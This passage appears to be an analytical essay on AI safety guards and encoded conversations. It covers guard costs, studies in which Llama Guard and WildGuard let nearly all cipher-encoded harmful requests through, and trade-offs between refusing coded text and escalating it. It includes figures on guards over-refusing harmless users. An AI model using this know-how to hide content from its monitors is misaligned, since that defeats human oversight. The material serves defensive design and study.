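An operator who wants a guard as capable as the model can run it on all traffic or only on conversations that a cheaper guard escalates. The average Claude.ai exchange has about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. Suppose that writing a token costs five times as much compute as reading one. The guarded model then uses

19,300 + 5 × 600 = 22,300 units

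and a guard of the same size that reads the whole exchange once uses 19,900. If the guard also writes out the plaintext, it uses 22,900. The table shows the extra compute, compared with running the model alone. The last column uses the 5.5% of traffic that the probe in Anthropic's production system escalates.

| What the equal-strength guard does | Extra compute on all traffic | Extra compute on 5.5% of traffic |
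|---|---|---|
| Reads the exchange and gives a score | 89% | 4.9% |
| Also writes out the plaintext | 103% | 5.6% |

Reserving the strong guard for escalated cases saves about 95% of its cost, but it can only catch what the first stage sends it. If the first stage escalates 60% of forbidden coded answers and the strong guard catches 95% of those, the system catches

0.60 × 0.95 = 57%

compared with 95% if the strong guard reads everything. Improving the strong guard to 100% would raise the total by only 3 points, so the first stage deserves most of the attention.

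The first stage only has to notice that a code may be in use. The Claude monitor that Youstra and colleagues tested noticed every visible cipher but missed many messages hidden in verse. A small model might recognise that the user has supplied a table of fifty code words even if it applies the table badly.

The operator can also send a random 1% of the remaining conversations to the strong guard, for less than 1% more compute. This would rarely stop a particular answer, but a user who repeated the same method in 300 conversations would have a 95% chance of at least one check:

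1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

These checks would also show the operator which codes the first stage misses, and the operator could then retrain that stage on them. Cunningham and colleagues similarly trained a probe on scores from a strong classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, the same model whose activations the probe read. The probe performed about as well when trained on ordinary labels, so the classifier's scores gave no clear advantage there.

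Whether to run the strong guard on everything depends on what a missed answer costs. In the example, it would catch 38 percentage points more of the forbidden coded answers, for extra compute equal to about 84% of the model's own. If one conversation in a million led to such an answer and an average conversation cost 10 cents to serve, full coverage would pay for itself when each missed answer did more than about $220,000 of damage:

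(0.84 × $0.10) / (0.38 × 0.000001) ≈ $220,000

Lowering the first stage's threshold would take less compute than having the strong guard read everything, so it would be worth trying first. Escalating 20% of traffic would use about 18% more compute than running the model alone.

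## Should a guard refuse text it cannot read?

Even a guard as strong as the model will get some answers it can't decode, because the key is in a file it never received or the code is too irregular. The operator has to decide whether the guard should, by default, let these answers through, block them, or pass them on for a closer look.

### What open guards do with ciphers

The two open guards in *Unread or Unenforced?* mostly let unreadable text through. Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics and encoded each in 19 ways. Twelve were ciphers or standard codes such as base64 and Morse. The other seven reordered the letters or words, or changed only how the text looked. Each prompt named its encoding but did not ask the reader to decode anything. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful requests each guard blocked in most of these conditions.

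| Form of the request | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 98 | 99 |
| Twelve ciphers and standard codes | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Letters in reverse order | 0 | 0 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Lookalike letters from other alphabets | 92 | 75 |
| Invisible characters between the letters | 83 | 71 |
| Full-width letters (used in East Asian typesetting) | 85 | 0 |

A guard can miss a harmful request because it never decoded the text. More training on verdicts would not fix that, since the guard has nothing to base a verdict on. A guard can also decode the text and still return "safe", which more training on verdicts could correct. The block rate counts both failures the same way.

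To separate the two failures, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on each guard's activations to tell harmful plain-text requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same probe, without retraining, to the guard's activations on encoded requests. If the probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the guard had recovered at least some of the content. The guard's verdict came from the same pass, so the researchers could compare it with the probe's result.

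A probe can also succeed for the wrong reasons. The table shows how many of the 19 encodings still gave a usable measurement as the researchers added stricter requirements.

| Requirement added | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| The probe does better than chance | 17 | 12 |
| It does better than chance among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| It clearly beats its own score on encodings that the guard's base model can't decode | 4 | 4 |
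| It works on requests that were not in its training data | 3 | 4 |

Length mattered because the harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, so a probe could do fairly well by picking the longer text. The third requirement removed the most striking result of the first analysis, in which Llama Guard seemed to recover the content of 77 of 100 harmful requests in a Caesar cipher while blocking none. The model it was built from couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the probe was probably responding to surface features. The last requirement was necessary because the probe had already seen the encoded requests in plain form. On unseen requests, its best score fell from 0.985 to 0.845, where 0.5 is guessing.

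Zhang and colleagues also tested whether announcing an encoding was enough to cause a block, by putting plain requests inside the sentence that announces it. For one encoding, WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain requests in this form but only 25 of 100 harmful encoded ones, so the researchers dropped that result. Three encodings remained for each guard, and one of them, reversed word order, was only a control because every word stays readable.

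Only the result for invisible characters, where the guards read but allowed 8 and 7 harmful requests in 100, clearly held up under these checks. With lookalike letters, the figures were 3 and 4, and the range across repeated splits of the data included zero. The guards probably never read the real ciphers, but a linear probe could miss content that a guard represents in a more complicated form.

Neither guard blocks ciphers on sight. A guard that blocked anything encoded would have scored near 100 in the rows where these two scored almost zero, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the probe. The probe matters for the disguises the guards did block. In the surviving encodings, the guards blocked at most 1 request in 100 without recovering its content, so there is little sign that they were reacting to the odd format.

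That count is less certain than the zeros for ciphers. It comes from a lenient threshold, which counts more requests as recovered, and from a probe that had already seen the requests in plain form. With a stricter threshold and unseen requests, the count rose from at most 4 in 100 to between 7 and 26. Some of the increase is an artefact, because a weaker probe misses content that the guard did recover.

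### Refusing the code at set-up

Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic's 2025 input classifier to block attempts to set up a code, along with any other request that would make the answer unreadable without the prompt. Their appendix includes the template used to present a conversation to the classifier. It instructs the classifier to check whether any turn contains information useful for chemical weapons, or whether the user tries to teach the model a cipher, a new language or another form of encryption. An attempt to teach any of these makes the conversation harmful "regardless of the actual content of the cipher or encryption". A completely unintelligible conversation also counts as harmful, "so we can investigate further".

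The trained input classifier used this template, as did an untrained baseline that the researchers compared it with. A similar template for answers appears in the same appendix, but only the baseline output guard used it. The paper describes no such rule for the trained output guard.

An exchange classifier needs such a rule less, because it can read the answer alongside the key. But Anthropic's first exchange classifier inherited the rule from the input classifier. Cunningham and colleagues trained the later ones with their standard method and don't say whether those still follow the rule.

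*Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a less strict default, in which encoded prompts reach the model and the guard checks the answers. AWS argues that decoding every prompt would slow the service down and wrongly block product codes, technical documentation and code examples. A separate filter blocks requests for encoded answers, which the guard might not be able to read. Customers who want stricter protection can block encoded text in both prompts and answers.

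The guide gives no error rates for these settings. Its examples are public encodings such as base64 and Morse, so it is unclear whether the filter would detect that a user had redefined two ordinary words.

### Harmless codes

People have many ordinary reasons to use a code with a chatbot. A teacher may want exercises in a Caesar cipher, a parent may want clues for a treasure hunt, and a novelist may want dialogue in an invented language. A rule against teaching a model a code would also prohibit the experiments with harmless ciphers by Fang and colleagues and in *Rashid*. How much a ban affects these users depends on its wording.

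| What the user wants | Ban on teaching the model a code | Ban on any encoded text |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure-hunt clues in the user's own letter table | Blocked | Blocked |
| Conversation practice in an invented language | Blocked | Depends on whether it counts as encoded |
| A plain-English lesson on how ciphers work | Allowed | Blocked if it includes an example in cipher |
| Help with a program that contains base64 data | Probably allowed | Blocked |

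These entries follow from the wording of the bans, which a trained classifier may not follow exactly. Sharma and colleagues' list of harmless topics, which they widened to reduce false alarms, includes cybersecurity concepts and blockchain technology, but no ciphers, word games or invented languages. Adding treasure hunts to the list would not help much while the training data labels every user-taught cipher as harmful.

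Maskey and colleagues included harmless text in cipher in their safety study, which most tests of guards leave out. They put several defences around GPT-4o and asked it to decode text in the Caesar, Atbash, Morse and Bacon ciphers. A good defence would let the model decode harmless text as often as before and stop it from writing out harmful text. The table shows exact match, averaged over the four ciphers.

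| Defence | Harmless text | Harmful instructions | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Filter that blocks improbable-looking text | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Llama Guard, reading the encrypted prompt | 48% | 41% | 48% |
| Llama Guard, reading the model's decoded answer | 49% | 5% | 12% |
| Self-Examination, in which GPT-4o checks its own answer | 48% | 6% | 2% |

The filter for improbable text is the closest of these to refusing whatever looks encoded. It cut decoding of harmless Caesar text from 90% to 10% but let Morse code through, including harmful text, perhaps because long runs of dots and dashes are easy to predict.

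Llama Guard had almost no effect when it read the ciphertext. When it read the decoded answer, it stopped most of the harmful text without affecting harmless users. The guard was the same in both cases, so the plaintext made the difference. In this test, the guard got the plaintext automatically because the model answered in plaintext. If a user asks for the answer in cipher, a guard placed after the model gets ciphertext and has to decode it first.

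Maskey and colleagues count part of this success as over-refusal. They argue that decoding a harmful instruction isn't the same as following it, and that a defence that blocks decoding refuses a legitimate task. A school that finds a threatening note in cipher, for example, needs to know what it says. By this standard, both effective defences refuse far too much, because they cut the decoding of harmful instructions from 42% to 5% or 6%. Other operators may be happy to block such text, especially if they can't tell who is asking.

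The researchers suggest that an input guard should warn the model about a suspicious prompt instead of refusing it, and that a second guard should check the model's output. They did not test this. They also suggest training small models to copy the guarded model's ability to decode ciphers, so that the input guard can decode the text it judges.

Decoding doesn't always reduce refusals, since guards in *Blind, Not Weak* refused more harmless prompts when they judged the original and decoded texts together.

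### The cost in a million conversations

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 0.1% of them define a cipher, and 99% of those are harmless.

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.99 = 990 harmless conversations

A guard that refuses every cipher at set-up would block all 990 harmless conversations. If the operator allows a refusal rate of 0.05%, about what Anthropic measured for its production system, the guard can refuse 500 of every million conversations. The rule against ciphers alone would cause nearly twice that many refusals. It would also stop the 10 harmful conversations if the guard noticed every cipher.

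The result depends mostly on how common ciphers are. The rule stays within the error budget only if ciphers appear in fewer than about 1 in 2,000 conversations, and they must be much rarer than that to leave room for other errors. The real rate could well be below 1 in 1,000.

If only 0.01% of conversations defined a cipher, the guard would refuse 99 harmless ones. That is only a fifth of the budget, but it includes every harmless user who wanted a code. A low average refusal rate can hide such groups in other fields too. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers hardly raised refusals on ordinary traffic, but they wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 1.5% in an easier test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones were blocking questions they couldn't understand.

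### Four policies for the same thousand conversations

Refusing at set-up is one of four things an operator can do with a coded conversation. The operator can also escalate it to a stronger decoder, ask for plain text instead, or deliver the answer and review it later. To compare them on the 1,000 conversations above, suppose that:

- the stronger decoder can read 90% of coded answers
- the judge catches 95% of the harmful texts it can read, and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones
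- 70% of harmless users are content with a plain answer

| Policy | Harmless users turned away (of 990) | Harmful conversations stopped (of 10, on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse at set-up | 990 | 10 |
| Escalate, and refuse what the decoder can't read | 117 | 9.6 |
| Escalate, and deliver what the decoder can't read | 18 | 8.6 |
| Ask for plain text | 311 | At least 9.5 |
| Deliver, and review later | 0 | 0 |

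Refusing at set-up turns away 873 more harmless users than escalating and refusing only the unreadable answers, and stops 0.45 more harmful conversations. That is about 1,900 harmless users turned away for each extra harmful conversation stopped, which only a very severe harm could justify.

The second classifier in Cunningham and colleagues' cascade already read about 100,000 of every million conversations, so sending it all 1,000 coded ones to decode would add at most 1% to its load. But escalation helps only if that classifier judges what the text means. If it learned from the same training data to flag any cipher, escalation would only delay the refusal.

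Of the 117 refusals under escalation, 99 happen because the decoder can't read a harmless answer and 18 because of errors of judgment. So improving the decoder helps harmless users more than improving the judge does. If the guard's other mistakes already account for 400 of the 500 refusals allowed, the decoder has to read about 92% of coded answers to keep the total within that limit.

The hardest part of the decision is whether to refuse text that the guard still can't read. In the table, refusing it blocks 99 harmless conversations for every harmful one. That figure assumes that harmful answers are no harder to decode than harmless ones, which is too optimistic, because people seeking harmful answers have a reason to choose codes that the guard can't read. If half of the harmful conversations were unreadable, refusing unreadable text would stop 5 more of them and block about 20 harmless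 conversations for each one stopped. The case for refusing unreadable text is therefore much stronger than the case for refusing all coded text.

A guard that asks for plain text doesn't need to decode anything and can judge the answer as it would any other. Someone who only wants to know when the train leaves loses little by reading "noon" instead of "blue". But plain text defeats the purpose of a treasure hunt or a language lesson, which is why 297 of the 311 users in the table leave.

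The service can often let these users keep their code by having the model write plain text, which a program encodes after the guard has judged it. For example, the program could use the user's table to turn "the train leaves at noon" into "the kite leaves at blue". If the program has the wrong table, the user gets a garbled answer, but the guard has still judged what the model wrote. The guard should also check the encoded version, because a user can choose code words that the operator doesn't allow. This design is untested, and it works only for codes that a program can apply. An invented language with its own grammar would still need one model to write it and another to read it.

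Delivering the answer and reviewing it later avoids refusing anyone, but it doesn't block harmful answers before users see them. A reviewer has more time than a live guard, so it can run several decoders, wait for a definition that appears later in the conversation, or ask a person to look. The findings can lead to a closed account or new training data for the guard.

How much later review protects depends on whether harm comes from one answer or many. Sharma and colleagues use a simplified model of a complex scientific process, in which every step must succeed. A step succeeds 95% of the time with full help from a model and 5% of the time without it. For a process of ten steps, a user with full help throughout succeeds with probability

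0.95^10 ≈ 60%

If a reviewer closes the account after five answers, the probability becomes

0.95^5 × 0.05^5 ≈ 0.00002%

or about 1 in 4 million. The real protection would be far weaker, because a user can open another account, recover from mistakes or find some of the steps elsewhere. But the comparison shows why a review that takes a day can still be useful against a long project. It is useless for the train time, which the user has as soon as the first answer arrives.

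If a person spent five minutes reviewing each of the 1,000 coded conversations in this example, the work would take 83 hours, and 990 of the conversations would be private ones in which the user had done nothing wrong. An automated decoder could clear most of them first, so that people would read only those it couldn't decode or judged harmful.
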